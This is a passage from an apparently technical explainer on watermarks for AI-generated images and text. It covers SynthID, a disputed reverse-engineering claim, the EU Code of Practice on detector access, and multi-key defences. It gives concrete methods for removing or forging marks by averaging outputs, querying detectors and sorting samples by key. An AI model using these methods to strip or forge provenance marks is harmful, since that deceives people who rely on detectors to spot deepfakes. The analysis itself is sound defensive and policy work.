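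The difficulty of learning them from Claude depends mostly on the context length. The redesigned test was positive with both 34 and 40 digits, so the context is at most 14 tokens long, provided the shift is the watermark and Claude splits digits as its token counts suggest. The test set no lower limit. If the context is four tokens long, common phrases leak as they do in red-green schemes. If it is 14, almost no context repeats in natural writing, so an attacker who relies on counting would learn almost nothing, however many responses they collected.

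## SynthID for images: the disputed reverse-engineering claim of April 2026

Google also uses the name SynthID for its image watermark. Unlike the text watermark, which is a published rule with a short random key, the image watermark comes from two neural networks that Google trained and keeps private. Outsiders therefore don't know the exact rule and have no short key to look for. In April 2026, a software developer claimed to have recovered the image watermark's pattern from about 200 images, and Google disputed the claim.

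### A secret made of two networks

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's watermarking system. After a model such as Gemini has finished an image, a network called the encoder slightly changes its pixels. A second network, the decoder, scores how likely an image is to carry the watermark. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use it with any image generator.

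In this kind of system, engineers train the two networks together. If f is the encoder, g the decoder, x an image and τ a random edit such as cropping or compression, training looks for the f and g that minimise

E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, E is the average over many images and edits, and d measures how different the marked image looks from the original. The networks end up using whatever faint signal survives editing and stays below the visibility limit ε. Nobody designs that signal by hand, and no short formula describes it.

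The encoder can also embed a payload, a string of bits that might identify the model or the customer. SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel image. In tests with 30 kinds of ordinary edits, its decoder recognised 99.98% of marked images, with a threshold set to flag about one unmarked image in 1,000.

The secret therefore consists of the two networks and the way the provider encodes the payload. A 136-bit payload doesn't protect the mark as a 136-bit key would, even though it has about 9 × 10⁴⁰ possible values. Every marked image contains a valid payload, so a forger who can copy the whole mark from one picture to another doesn't have to guess one. An attacker also doesn't need the original networks, since a good enough imitation of the encoder could mark any picture.

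### Why averaging exposes a fixed mark

A learned watermark becomes easy to study if part of the signal that the encoder adds is the same in every image. Suppose each image has 250,000 pixels, and each pixel's brightness varies around a known average with a standard deviation of 50 levels. The encoder raises half of the pixels by one level and lowers the other half by one, always in the same secret pattern.

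Nobody can see a change of one level, but the provider knows the pattern and can compare the pixels that should be brighter with those that should be darker. Across 250,000 pixels, the picture's content mostly cancels out, and a marked image scores about 10 standard deviations above an unmarked one.

An attacker who doesn't know the pattern can average many marked images, pixel by pixel. The content differs between images, so it fades from the average by a factor of the square root of the number of images, while the mark is the same in every image and keeps its strength. In the table, the attacker uses the average to guess which pixels the encoder raised, then adds the guessed pattern to an unmarked picture.

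| Images averaged | Content left over (levels) | Mark (levels) | Pixels guessed correctly | Score of the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 51% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 58% | 1.6 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 1 | 84% | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 98% | 9.5 |

If the detector's threshold is 4, a forgery passes on average after about 700 images, when the attacker still has 30% of the pixels wrong. With only 100 images, the attacker could reach the threshold by adding the pattern three times as strongly, at some cost in quality. The security level that Cayre and colleagues derived for spread-spectrum marks gives 2,500 images here, which is where the leftover content and the mark are equally strong. (Neighbouring pixels in real pictures resemble each other, so the exact figures apply only to the example.)

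The attacker needs far fewer images when their content varies less. With a standard deviation of 5 levels instead of 50, a hundredth as many are enough. In this example, someone who has a single image both before and after marking can recover the whole pattern by subtracting one version from the other.

An encoder can prevent this by adapting the mark to each picture. If it raises a given pixel's value in half of the images and lowers it equally in the other half, the changes average out to about zero, however many images the attacker collects. Marked images must still have something in common for the decoder to recognise them, but this can be a relationship between the mark and the picture, which simple averaging doesn't reveal.

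### Averaging tests on research watermarks

Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024), in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, tested an averaging attack on ten image watermarks and two audio watermarks from the research literature. They averaged up to 5,000 marked images and subtracted the average of unmarked ones, which were the originals in one version of the attack and unrelated photographs in the other.

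The results depended on whether the watermark adapted to the image. Five of the watermarks used much the same pattern in every image, and subtracting it badly damaged detection. For three of them, the detector did little better than guessing or the decoder got only 56 to 57% of the payload bits right. For a fourth, RoSteALS, the decoder got only 24% right. Guessing would get half of the bits right, so the subtraction had inverted most of the payload instead of erasing it, and a provider who noticed could flip the bits back. Watermarks that adapted to the image kept an accuracy above 95%.

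The fifth watermark, Tree-Ring, hides a ring-shaped pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts. Researchers had regarded it as very robust because it survived blurring and noise strong enough to ruin a picture. Yang and colleagues found that it left a faint ripple in the finished images. After they subtracted the ripple, a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked images found only 14% of the marked ones. They could also forge the mark by adding the ripple to clean pictures. When they averaged 500 images to estimate the ripple, the forgeries' scores overlapped with those of genuine marked images, so no threshold could separate them. A watermark's ability to survive ordinary edits is evidently a poor guide to whether it will stay secret.

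Removal worked even better when the average contained only five images, but this was because the average still showed traces of those images, and subtracting the traces damaged the target image. The attacker needed more than 50 pairs, or more than 100 unpaired images, to avoid most visible damage.

Simply adding or subtracting an averaged pattern doesn't always work. Averaging 5,000 images marked with Stable Signature, one of the adaptive schemes, produced a repeating grid, but subtracting it hardly affected the decoder. For the audio watermark WavMark, subtracting the averaged pattern made the payload easier to read. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) reports that BitMark's detector accepted the average of 5,000 marked images as marked. The probability of this happening by chance was about 3 in 10³³. Adding that average to clean images spoiled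 them without affecting the detector enough to forge the mark, and subtracting it from marked images to remove the mark worked no better. But the researchers did forge the mark, with little visible change, after querying the detector repeatedly to tune a subtler way of inserting the pattern.

*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) observes that many learned watermarks are fairly static because training usually doesn't force the mark to depend on the content. Yang and colleagues recommend adaptive marks and advise providers to use any one mark on fewer images. Mixing several marks also helps. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025), choosing among four keys cut the success rate of averaging forgeries against Tree-Ring from 100% to 2%.

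### What Google prepared for

Gowal and colleagues had considered attacks of this kind before the April dispute. In their threat model, an attacker mainly wants to remove or forge the mark. The attacker may first try to steal the networks, manipulate the payload, or find hidden keys, such as those used to encode the payload, which they call secret extraction. Some attackers can only use the public service, while others have the networks themselves, private keys, or pairs of original and marked images. Gowal and colleagues note that such pairs make attacks on a system like theirs much easier.

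SynthID's main defence against copying a watermark is to make it depend on the image. During training, its developers add penalties that reduce the chance that a watermark taken from one image will work on another. This should weaken any fixed pattern but may not eliminate it.

Providers also control how the mark varies. If a user repeats a request with the same random seed, the system should ideally return the same marked image. Otherwise the user could get one picture with two different marks and subtract one copy from the other to see how the marks differ. The marks should vary between images that are similar but not identical, because an attacker who can predict what a simple picture looks like without a mark has something close to a marked and an unmarked copy of the same image. Providers can also leave some content unmarked, such as nearly uniform images.

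Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible. They aim to make attacks through the public service too expensive to carry out at scale, a more modest goal than the guarantees cryptographers seek for undetectable watermarks. The experiments in their paper measure SynthID-O's visual quality and its resistance to ordinary edits, but not how many marked images an attacker would need to learn a useful part of the pattern.

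### The claim and the denial

Weatherbed (2026) reported in The Verge article *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* that a developer using the name Aloshdenny had published software and a written account of the claimed reverse-engineering. The developer said they had recovered the watermark's pattern from about 200 Gemini images with some signal processing, without neural networks or inside access. The software could supposedly remove the watermark from Google's images or add it to other pictures.

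Aloshdenny described the removal results more cautiously. The best the developer could do was "confuse the decoder enough that it gives up", which left the mark partly in place. The developer also called SynthID "genuinely good engineering". Myriam Khan, a Google spokesperson, told The Verge that "it is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." Weatherbed, who had not tried the software, concluded that nobody seemed to have reverse-engineered SynthID well enough for an unskilled person to download a tool and remove or add the mark.

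Critics online pointed out that the project measured its success with the developer's own detector, not Google's. This is a serious weakness because, if the developer had mistaken some other regularity for the watermark, the detector would look for that same regularity and report success whenever the software removed it.

Two hundred images may be plenty if their content varies little and the mark has a fixed part, so the number of images isn't a good reason to dismiss the claim. It is harder to know whether a recurring pattern comes from the watermark, because the image generator or the file format could also leave one. Google marks all its generated images, so outsiders have no unmarked output from the same model for comparison. Desyatirikov's test of Claude's text had a similar problem.

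Aloshdenny and Google disagree less about removal than the headline suggests. If the tool sometimes confuses the decoder, both Aloshdenny's account and Google's statement that the tool doesn't systematically remove watermarks could be true. Neither gives a success rate measured with Google's detector. A useful test would report that rate and compare it with the effect of an unrelated change of the same strength, because any large enough change can confuse a decoder.

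Inserting the watermark would matter more than removing it, but Google's quoted statement addresses only removal, and the published account doesn't establish that Google's detector accepts pictures with an inserted mark. Finding a real pattern isn't always enough to forge a watermark. BitMark's detector accepted forgeries only after the researchers had tuned their method against it. At most, the evidence suggests that Aloshdenny may have found a fixed component of SynthID's watermark. It doesn't show that the developer could forge the mark, and the developer did not recover Google's networks or its method of encoding payloads.

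In *MARKNULL*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result on removal alone. They removed the mark from all 20 images they generated with Google's Imagen 3, as checked through Gemini. Their method assumes no knowledge of the watermark and doesn't recover its pattern or any key, so it doesn't help anyone forge the mark.

### Replacing a leaked encoder

If an attacker did learn to copy the mark, Google couldn't respond as quickly as a provider that only has to replace a random number, because it would have to train a new encoder and check that people can't see the new mark. For the quality tests in their paper, Gowal and colleagues collected 10,000 human ratings for each watermark they compared.

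They treat the encoder as fixing a watermark's version, since a provider must still be able to recognise images already in circulation. They write that once an encoder is in use, it is difficult to make its marks more varied or to prevent someone from extracting them. The decoder is much easier to update. They therefore give more weight to attacks that only a change to the encoder can stop.

An updated decoder can help if forged marks differ slightly from genuine ones, as Yang and colleagues' less accurate Tree-Ring forgeries did. But if a forger had a perfect copy of the encoder, no decoder could tell the forged marks from genuine ones. Gowal and colleagues suggest also checking suspicious images against a database of fingerprints, which are compact numerical descriptions of every image the provider has generated. The provider would accept a mark only if the image also matched a stored fingerprint.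 Storage costs and false matches grow with the database, so Gowal and colleagues expect a provider to keep fingerprints only for a limited time.

Older images would remain a problem even if Google changed the encoder. In October 2026, gen-ai.news reported Google's count of 180 billion images and videos with SynthID watermarks (*Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). If the decoder kept accepting a compromised mark, forgers could keep using it. If it stopped, genuine images that carry only that version would lose their watermark as evidence of their origin.

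### One watermark, several companies

Other companies now use SynthID too. Google's 2025 blog post *SynthID Detector* announced NVIDIA as the first outside partner, for videos from its Cosmos models. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced on 19 May that it was adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. OpenAI extended this to audio in July. That month, Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026) also listed Apple, ElevenLabs and Kakao as partners.

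Companies have good reason to share a watermark, because anyone checking a picture would need many detectors if each company used its own. Gowal and colleagues believe watermarking helps against misinformation only if companies mark content consistently, with as few schemes as possible.

Sharing also creates more ways for the secret to leak. Gowal and colleagues note that when Google offers its watermark as a service, the customer has access to pairs of original and marked images and possibly to secrets. In the invented example, one such pair revealed what an outsider would need thousands of images to estimate. Every partner therefore has to protect its unmarked originals as well as any software or keys it receives. An outsider could also pool images from several companies if their encoders leave the same fixed signal.

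The damage from a leak depends on how much the partners share. Payloads can distinguish between customers, and OpenAI says its public checking tool looks for a SynthID mark "originating from OpenAI". If a forger could copy only one company's payload, other companies' marks might still be reliable, but a forger who could write any payload could make a picture appear to come from any of them. Google hasn't disclosed whether its partners use the same encoder as Gemini or separately trained versions. SynthID-O is a distinct variant, so even a correct pattern recovered from Gemini's images might not work on a partner's.

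In the worst case, the partners would share one encoder. All of them would have to replace it, and until they did, a positive result would be less trustworthy for every company's images. Public detectors would spread the effect further. Google opened its detector worldwide in October 2026, and Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models*, reported that it would soon also recognise content from Apple's models.

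People already rely on these results in politics. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes how the mark exposed a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell, even after people had taken screenshots of it and shared them across several platforms. Someone able to forge the mark could add it to a genuine photograph so that a detector identifies it as AI-generated.

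OpenAI's safeguards deal better with a missing watermark than with a forged one. OpenAI draws no firm conclusion when its tool finds no watermark, because someone may have removed it. But it treats a detected watermark as evidence that its software made the image. OpenAI also attaches cryptographically signed metadata, under an industry standard called C2PA. Someone who had learned to copy the watermark still couldn't produce that signature without OpenAI's signing key. But screenshots and uploads often strip the metadata, so its absence wouldn't expose a forgery, and in those cases the watermark may be the only evidence left.

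## Public access to watermark detectors: the European Union's Code of Practice

A watermark helps someone who receives a suspicious picture or essay only if they can check for it. But the detectors now in wide use compute every answer from a secret key, so each answer reveals a little about that key. Cryptographers call a service that answers queries this way an oracle. Since August 2026, European law has required providers of generative AI to make their output detectable, so they have had to decide who may query their detectors and how much the answers should disclose.

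### What a detector's answers reveal

In 1998 Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described how someone could learn a watermark from a detector that answers only yes or no. Researchers call their method the sensitivity attack, and a detector that simply adds up pixels shows how it works. Take the earlier example, in which the encoder secretly raises or lowers each of 250,000 pixels by one level. If wᵢ is 1 for a pixel it raises and −1 for a pixel it lowers, and xᵢ is the pixel's brightness compared with the average, the detector computes

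S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and answers yes if S is above a threshold.

The attacker starts with a picture that scores just above the detector's threshold, which they can make by fading a watermarked picture until the detector's answer is about to change. Then they brighten one pixel. If the answer is still yes, the encoder raises that pixel's value, and if it changes to no, the encoder lowers it.

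Each yes-or-no answer from the detector gives at most one bit of information, which here settles one pixel. Recovering the whole pattern takes 250,000 queries, but a forger can stop after about 100,000 and guess the rest. That gets 70% of the pixels right, which on average is enough to reach a threshold of four standard deviations.

An attacker learns almost nothing from a yes-or-no answer when the picture is far from the detection threshold, because changing one pixel can't change the answer. An exact score is informative for any picture, and the attacker can use it to work out how the watermark changed several pixels at once. If the attacker brightens seven pixels by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 levels, the score changes by a different amount for each combination of pixels the watermark raised and lowered.

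| What the detector returns | Pixels settled per query | Queries for a passing forgery |
|---|---|---|
| An exact score | up to 7 | about 14,000 |
| Yes or no | at most 1 | about 100,000 |
| Yes or no, with 1,000 queries a day per account | at most 1 | about 100,000, or 100 days with one account |

A rate limit slows the attacker but doesn't reduce how much they learn from each answer. The attacker can also split the queries across many accounts, because once they have the starting picture, no query depends on the answer to another. With 100 accounts, they could send all the queries in a day.

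Real detectors are rarely this simple. SynthID's image detector is a neural network, so an attacker can't read off a list of pixels, but can still learn from its answers near the threshold which small changes count for and against the watermark. Text detectors are also at risk. In *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an approximate copy of one from a limited number of queries.

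### Scores and noise in a 2024 experiment

In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much an attacker gains from a text detector that returns scores. They tested the red-green scheme, its fixed-list version Unigram and a distortion-free watermark on Llama 2 7B. The attacker generated text with an unwatermarked model, favouring tokens that raised the detector's score. The detector accepted 98% of the forgeries as watermarked for the first two schemes and 85% for the distortion-free one.

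Forging a text by querying the detector took just under three queries per token, or about 590 for a 200-token text. Jovanović and colleagues' automated attack took thousands of prompts to steal the watermark's rule before the first forgery, but a stolen rule works for any number of texts. A forger who relies on the detector has to query it again for each one.

In the removal attack, the attacker also saw the marked model's five most likely tokens at each step, with their probabilities. If half of the vocabulary is green, at least one of the five is red about 97% of the time. By favouring tokens that lowered the score, the attacker got 96 to 100% of texts past the detector with 1.5 to 2.7 queries per token. On the red-green scheme, the median z-score fell to 1.43, below the threshold of 4, and the text was about as fluent as ordinary marked text.

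Pang and colleagues then tried adding enough noise to the score to hide the effect of changing one token. With one-token contexts and half of the vocabulary green, replacing one token in a 200-token text changes z by at most 0.28, so fairly little noise is enough. They computed the noise from a secret key and the submitted text, so that the same text always gets the same noise. If the noise were fresh for each query, an attacker could submit the same text many times and average the answers.

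On the red-green scheme, the noise cut the forger's success from 98% to zero and the detector's accuracy from 98.2% to 97.2%. One more wrong answer in every hundred matters little in an experiment, but it is serious for a service that checks millions of texts. The forger in the test also made no adjustment for the noise. Pang and colleagues acknowledged that someone who changes several tokens at once might still see a difference, though with many more queries.

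The noise protects less well against removal, because an attacker who can't read the scores chooses tokens almost at random, which also weakens a watermark. Pang and colleagues recommended combining noise with rate limits and identity checks.

### Article 50 and the Code

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way and to make them detectable. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The article doesn't specify who may use a detector or what the detector must return.

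Those details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June. The Commission describes the Code as voluntary and says it adds no obligations to those in the Act. A provider that doesn't sign must still obey Article 50 and show its compliance in some other way. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

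By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission. Massin, who heads Google's public policy work with the EU institutions, warned that overlapping labels and disclosures could confuse the people they are meant to help.

Signatories promise a free detection tool for every kind of mark they use. The tool must be open to the general public if they may see the content. If the detector is expensive to run, a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send very large numbers of requests.

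The tool can be a published specification, a program or an online service. For watermarks like SynthID-Text, only the online service keeps the key away from outsiders. A working specification would have to include the key, and anyone who had the program could search it for the key. (Some newer designs let people verify a mark without a secret.)

The Code makes an exception for free-form text, meaning text that isn't inside a file such as a PDF. Signatories must watermark it if it is longer than 200 tokens, but they may limit access to the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. The Code allows this because text detectors are less reliable and could mislead people, not because their answers leak information about the key. Signatories must lift the restriction when more reliable detectors become the state of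 the art.

A stronger red-green watermark makes the detector more reliable but also makes the watermark's rule easier to learn. A provider might therefore have to open its detector to the public just when the model's outputs and the detector's answers reveal the most about that rule.

A separate clause requires signatories to follow cybersecurity best practice in protecting access to a detector where uncontrolled use could compromise the watermark's security. This gives providers grounds to limit the public's queries for images too, though the Code doesn't specify how far those limits may go.

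### Promises that make a key harder to protect

Under the European Commission's Code, authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups get free access to watermark detectors "without any restriction on the volume of requests". The Code also encourages signatories to use rate limits against attackers. The quoted phrase may mean only that providers can't charge these groups for heavy use. If it also rules out rate limits for them, an attacker who poses as a researcher or steals a journalist's login could send unlimited queries.

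The privacy rules require signatories to delete submitted content straight after checking it, and allow them to keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse. This makes it hard to follow Kirchenbauer and colleagues' advice to watch for people who submit many small variants of one text. A provider could perhaps store short fingerprints of the texts, if regulators accept those as minimal data. The noise that Pang and colleagues proposed avoids the problem, because the software computes it from the submitted text and needs no record of earlier queries.

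A provider that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still recognises content the provider marked earlier, so it can't simply stop accepting a mark that has leaked.

Results must state whether they are based on metadata or a watermark. They may also show how much of the content is AI-generated, and which parts. The Code suggests reserving this detail for some users to avoid confusing others. The restriction would also help secrecy, because a forger who can see which passages are marked can tell which edits worked.

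Signatories must assess how well their marks withstand copying, removal, regeneration and modification, and whether the detector can tell that someone has altered a mark to misrepresent where the content came from. But they decide which attacks are plausible, and they may use their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. Having independent experts attack the marks is optional. The Code sets no minimum number of samples or queries that a key must withstand, so two providers could both comply while providing very different levels of security.

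By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. They can adopt a standard way of passing queries between services, run a shared detector, or put a public signpost in the content showing which detector to use. The law firm Freshfields notes that an earlier draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in audio, images and video, which is now one of the options.

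A signpost would make a presence test unnecessary without revealing anything about the key. Passing queries between services is riskier, because if the intermediary doesn't reveal who is asking, a provider can no longer limit queries per person and has to trust the intermediary to do so.

### A private preview and a public check

Anthropic uses the exception for text. Its watermark detector is in private preview, open to the kinds of organisation the Code lists and to some companies that need to check marks on their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Anyone can use a separate free tool to check files for signed metadata.

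Google has put its checks into consumer products. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that people can upload an image and ask whether Google's AI made it. In May 2026, 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio to Search* reported that people had used the checks 50 million times and that Google was extending them to Search and Chrome. ARY News' *Google SynthID AI watermarking expands to Chrome and Search* reported that Google had at that point decided against a public portal. Google then opened its detector worldwide in October. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Google also offers organisations a detection service through Google Cloud.

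A private preview lets Anthropic see who is using the detector and cut off anyone who behaves suspiciously. It also reduces the number of people who might misread a result. Anthropic warns that a text can carry the mark even if Claude only proofread or translated it, and a teacher who doesn't know this might punish a student who only used Claude to check spelling. But restricting access also means the student can't run the detector to dispute the accusation, and it doesn't stop anyone from studying Claude's outputs.

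The best argument for a public check is that hoax pictures spread fast, so the people who see them need an answer at once. Easier access also helps professionals. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, points out that fact-checkers have had to upload images by hand to each company's checker. Under the Code, others could build tools that automate this.

But automated access also helps attackers, and heavy traffic makes them harder to notice. In the invented example, the 100,000 queries a forger needs would be only 0.2% of 50 million checks. The Gemini app combines the watermark check with its own reasoning, which makes its answers less clear to honest users and may also give attackers a less clear signal than the raw result would.

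The two policies differ partly because they cover different kinds of content. The Code wouldn't let Google reserve its image detector for experts when the public sees the images. Anthropic's caution about text seems right while the results are so easy to misread. For images, a hoax that nobody can check seems worse than leaking some extra information about the key, provided the detector returns only a yes or no.

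### A watermark designed for a public detector

In October 2026, Lee and Chang proposed an image watermark that stays hard to remove even if attackers can send the detector large batches of queries (*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*). They started from the secret rotation that Lee, Fang and colleagues had suggested for marks hidden in the signs of an image generator's starting noise.

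Lee and Chang first showed that a detector's answers can reveal the rotation. Their attacker submits many copies of a marked list, each randomly altered just enough that some fail the check. The changes that cause failures tend to point in the directions the detector uses, and an unmixing technique like the one Cayre and colleagues used can recover those directions. For lists of 16,384 numbers, this took about 268 million queries and 23 hours on five GPUs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the recovered directions averaged 0.87 to 0.99, compared with about 0.008 for random guesses.

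An attack on a public service would be much slower than the experiment, which evidently ran the detector directly on lists of numbers. Generating a picture for every query, at 2.5 seconds per picture, would have taken the same GPUs about four years. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, an attacker with 1,000 accounts would need about nine months, but would have to do this only once because every image uses the same rotation.

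The new watermark adds a second rotation that the software uses for one image and never again. For each image, the software:

1. draws a fresh random number r;
2. writes r into the signs of the first half of the list, using a pseudorandom code;
3. sets the signs of the second half to a keyed pattern computed from r;
4. rotates the second half in a way that depends on r;
5. rotates the whole list with the long-term secret rotation.

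The detector undoes the long-term rotation, reads r from the first half, undoes the one-time rotation and compares the second half with the expected pattern.

Lee and Chang make the second half less tolerant of errors than the first, so a random change big enough to spoil the first half will almost certainly spoil the second half too. The detector's result therefore depends almost entirely on the second half, and what an attacker learns about one image's second half does not help with the next image. When Lee and Chang repeated their attack on the new scheme, the match never exceeded 0.01.

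Lee and Chang's guarantee covers an attacker who sends all the queries before seeing any answers and then receives a new marked image to attack. They prove that a change of a given size by this attacker is at most negligibly more likely to remove the mark than random noise √2 times as large (about 41% larger). The extra 41% allows for an attacker who learns to tell the two halves apart and puts the whole change into one of them.

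The proof assumes that the pseudorandom code, the pseudorandom function and the method for generating rotations are all secure. It also requires a large enough gap between the error rates that the two halves tolerate, about 3.7 percentage points for a list of 16,384 numbers. For their tests, Lee and Chang used the code from Gunn, Zhao and Song's watermark, which Wang and colleagues had found far too weak at its usual settings. Wang's attacks don't carry over directly, because they read the codeword from the signs, which the rotations now hide, but the guarantee still depends on the code being secure.

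The proof doesn't cover an attacker who chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. Lee and Chang expect that such an attacker could approximate the long-term rotation with enough queries. They suggest rate limits and delays, which work better here than against a batch of queries because the attacker has to wait for each answer before choosing the next query. The proof also covers only removal, not forgery, and only changes to the starting noise, so other ways of altering a picture need testing. In Lee and Chang's tests with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the detector recognised 93% of marked images after heavy JPEG compression and all of them after an attack that adds noise and regenerates the picture.

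The scheme's overhead is modest. It needs about 25% more memory than the earlier defence. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, marking adds 0.1 seconds to the 2.5 seconds it takes to generate a picture, and decoding takes 0.2 seconds. With the larger SDXL model, marking takes 1.2 seconds and decoding takes 1.9 seconds. Google couldn't simply add the scheme to SynthID, because SynthID uses a trained network to mark finished pictures and doesn't change the starting noise.

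## Using several keys, and other ways to limit a leak

A provider that can't stop outsiders from learning about its key can try to limit how useful that knowledge is. It can mark different responses with different keys, replace its keys regularly, check texts for traces of forgery, or use a signature that the public can check but can't produce. None of these helps much once a thief has the secret, but they differ in what the thief can do and how the provider can recover.

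### One key per response

Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Watermark Stealing Attacks in Generative Models via Multi-Key Watermarking*, propose that a provider keep r secret keys and pick one at random for every query. The detector tests each text against all r keys and accepts it only if exactly one of them matches. If no key matches, the text counts as unmarked. If two or more match, the detector treats the text as a likely forgery. The method works with any watermark, since it changes only the choice of key and the detector's rule. (The current version of the paper has the title *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*.)

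If a provider uses the red-green scheme with four keys, someone who collects its responses gets an unlabelled mixture of four patterns. In any context, the tokens that stand out most are green under three or four of the keys. A forger who favours these tokens raises all four scores together. Favouring them slightly leaves every score below the threshold, while favouring them strongly takes several above it.

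If each key matches the forgery with probability a, independently of the others, the probability that exactly one matches is

r · a · (1 − a)^(r−1).

With four keys, this gives:

| Chance that a given key matches | No key matches | Exactly one matches | Two or more match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 25% | 32% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 6% | 25% | 69% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

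The forger's chance of success is highest when a = 1/r, which limits it to (1 − 1/r)^(r−1). The paper's introduction originally gave the limit as 1/r, or 25% with four keys, but its theorem supports only a weaker limit of 42%. Adding more keys hardly lowers the limit, which never falls below about 37%.

The measured rates were lower. Aremu and colleagues ran Jovanović and colleagues' attack on four red-green variants and counted a forgery only if it was harmful and the detector accepted it. The attack succeeded in 64 to 87% of attempts with one key and 15 to 26% with four. On a larger model, success on one set of harmful prompts fell from 75% with one key to 50% with two, 21% with four and 12% with eight. Against a forger who had trained a model to imitate the watermarked text, four keys cut success from 74–82% to 1–6%.

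These forgers didn't know about the extra keys. A forger who did could weaken the push until each key matched about a quarter of the time, which should bring the success rate closer to 42%.

For the image watermark Tree-Ring, using four keys limited the success rate of forgery by averaging to 2%, but only when the forger averaged at least 200 images. With five images, 45% of forgeries passed, perhaps because such a small sample can come mostly from one key, but the forged pictures were of poor quality.

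More keys also give unmarked text more chances to match by accident. Suppose a detector uses four keys, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked texts, independently of the others. If the detector accepts any match, it wrongly flags 1 − 0.999⁴, or 0.3994%, of unmarked texts. Requiring exactly one match lowers this only to 0.3988%, because unmarked text almost never matches two keys.

Aremu and colleagues therefore also raise the threshold for each key. To keep the total at 0.1%, each of the four keys may flag only 0.025% of unmarked texts. For a 200-token text and green lists that cover half the vocabulary, the detector requires about 125 green tokens instead of 122. In the paper's tests, which allowed a total false-positive rate of 1%, the detector detected all genuine watermarked texts with one key and 97% with four.

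The rule can also reveal attempted forgery. A text that matches two keys is suspicious, whereas a failed forgery under a single key looks like any unmarked text. But a student who pastes together several genuine responses can also produce a text that matches two keys, so Aremu and colleagues recommend that a person review such cases before anyone makes an accusation.

Someone who steals one key can write text that matches only that key, and the detector will accept it. They could also add the stolen key's pattern to a genuine response marked with another key, so that the detector rejects it. The provider can withdraw the stolen key, but with four keys it can no longer detect the mark on about a quarter of its past output. If all the keys are on one server, a thief will probably get them all.

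### Sorting the samples by key

Aremu and colleagues write that their method resists forgery "independently of the number of samples collected by the attacker". This holds only if the attacker can't tell which responses share a key. Their theorem also assumes that a forged text is equally likely to match each key and that the matches are independent.

Independence matters because a forger who copies the mark from a single response matches exactly one key every time. Attackers have done this to Tree-Ring with one marked image, and extra keys don't prevent it. Extra keys also don't help when someone edits a genuine response. Pang and colleagues had GPT-4 make marked texts false by changing fewer than three words in each, and 94% still scored above the detector's threshold.

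Collecting more responses can also help an attacker sort them by key. Aremu and colleagues gave one attacker labelled examples from four keys to train a classifier. Increasing the number of examples per key from 100 to 5,000 raised the classifier's accuracy from 38% to 92% and the share of forgeries that succeeded from 6% to 65%.

Another attacker had no labels and grouped responses by the words they used. As the number of responses per key increased from 100 to 5,000, the attacker's success rate rose from 18% to 62% against Unigram, the fixed-list scheme, and from 2% to 38% against SelfHash. So more samples do help an attacker who sorts them. Unigram is easier to sort because every response marked with the same key favours the same words. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) also warns that withholding the labels isn't enough to stop an attacker from telling the keys apart.

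Distortion-free watermarks may be even easier to attack. With Gumbel sampling and four keys, a model gives at most four different answers to the same prompt, one for each key, however many times it is asked. Aremu and colleagues tested only red-green schemes on text, so their results don't show how much this would help a forger.

The ceiling also applies to each attempt separately. A forger who succeeds 42% of the time has about a 93% chance that at least one of five independent attempts passes. If the detector is private, the forger can't tell which attempts passed, and releasing all five may expose the campaign. A public detector would let the forger discard the failures.

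### Removing the mark by averaging over keys

Using several keys lets an attacker remove the watermark by averaging. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, by Pang and colleagues, describes an attacker who gives the marked model the same text many times and records which token comes next each time. The attacker then picks a token at random according to these frequencies, adds it to the text and repeats.

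If "sunny" and "cold" are equally likely without a watermark, a single key that puts only "sunny" on the green list, with a bonus of 2, makes it appear 88% of the time, however often the attacker queries the model. With seven keys, four might favour "sunny" and three "cold", so "sunny" appears about 55% of the time. A text written from these averages is close to what the unmarked model would write and does not strongly match any key.

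On the red-green scheme, Pang and colleagues compared this attack with forgery from a stolen pattern:

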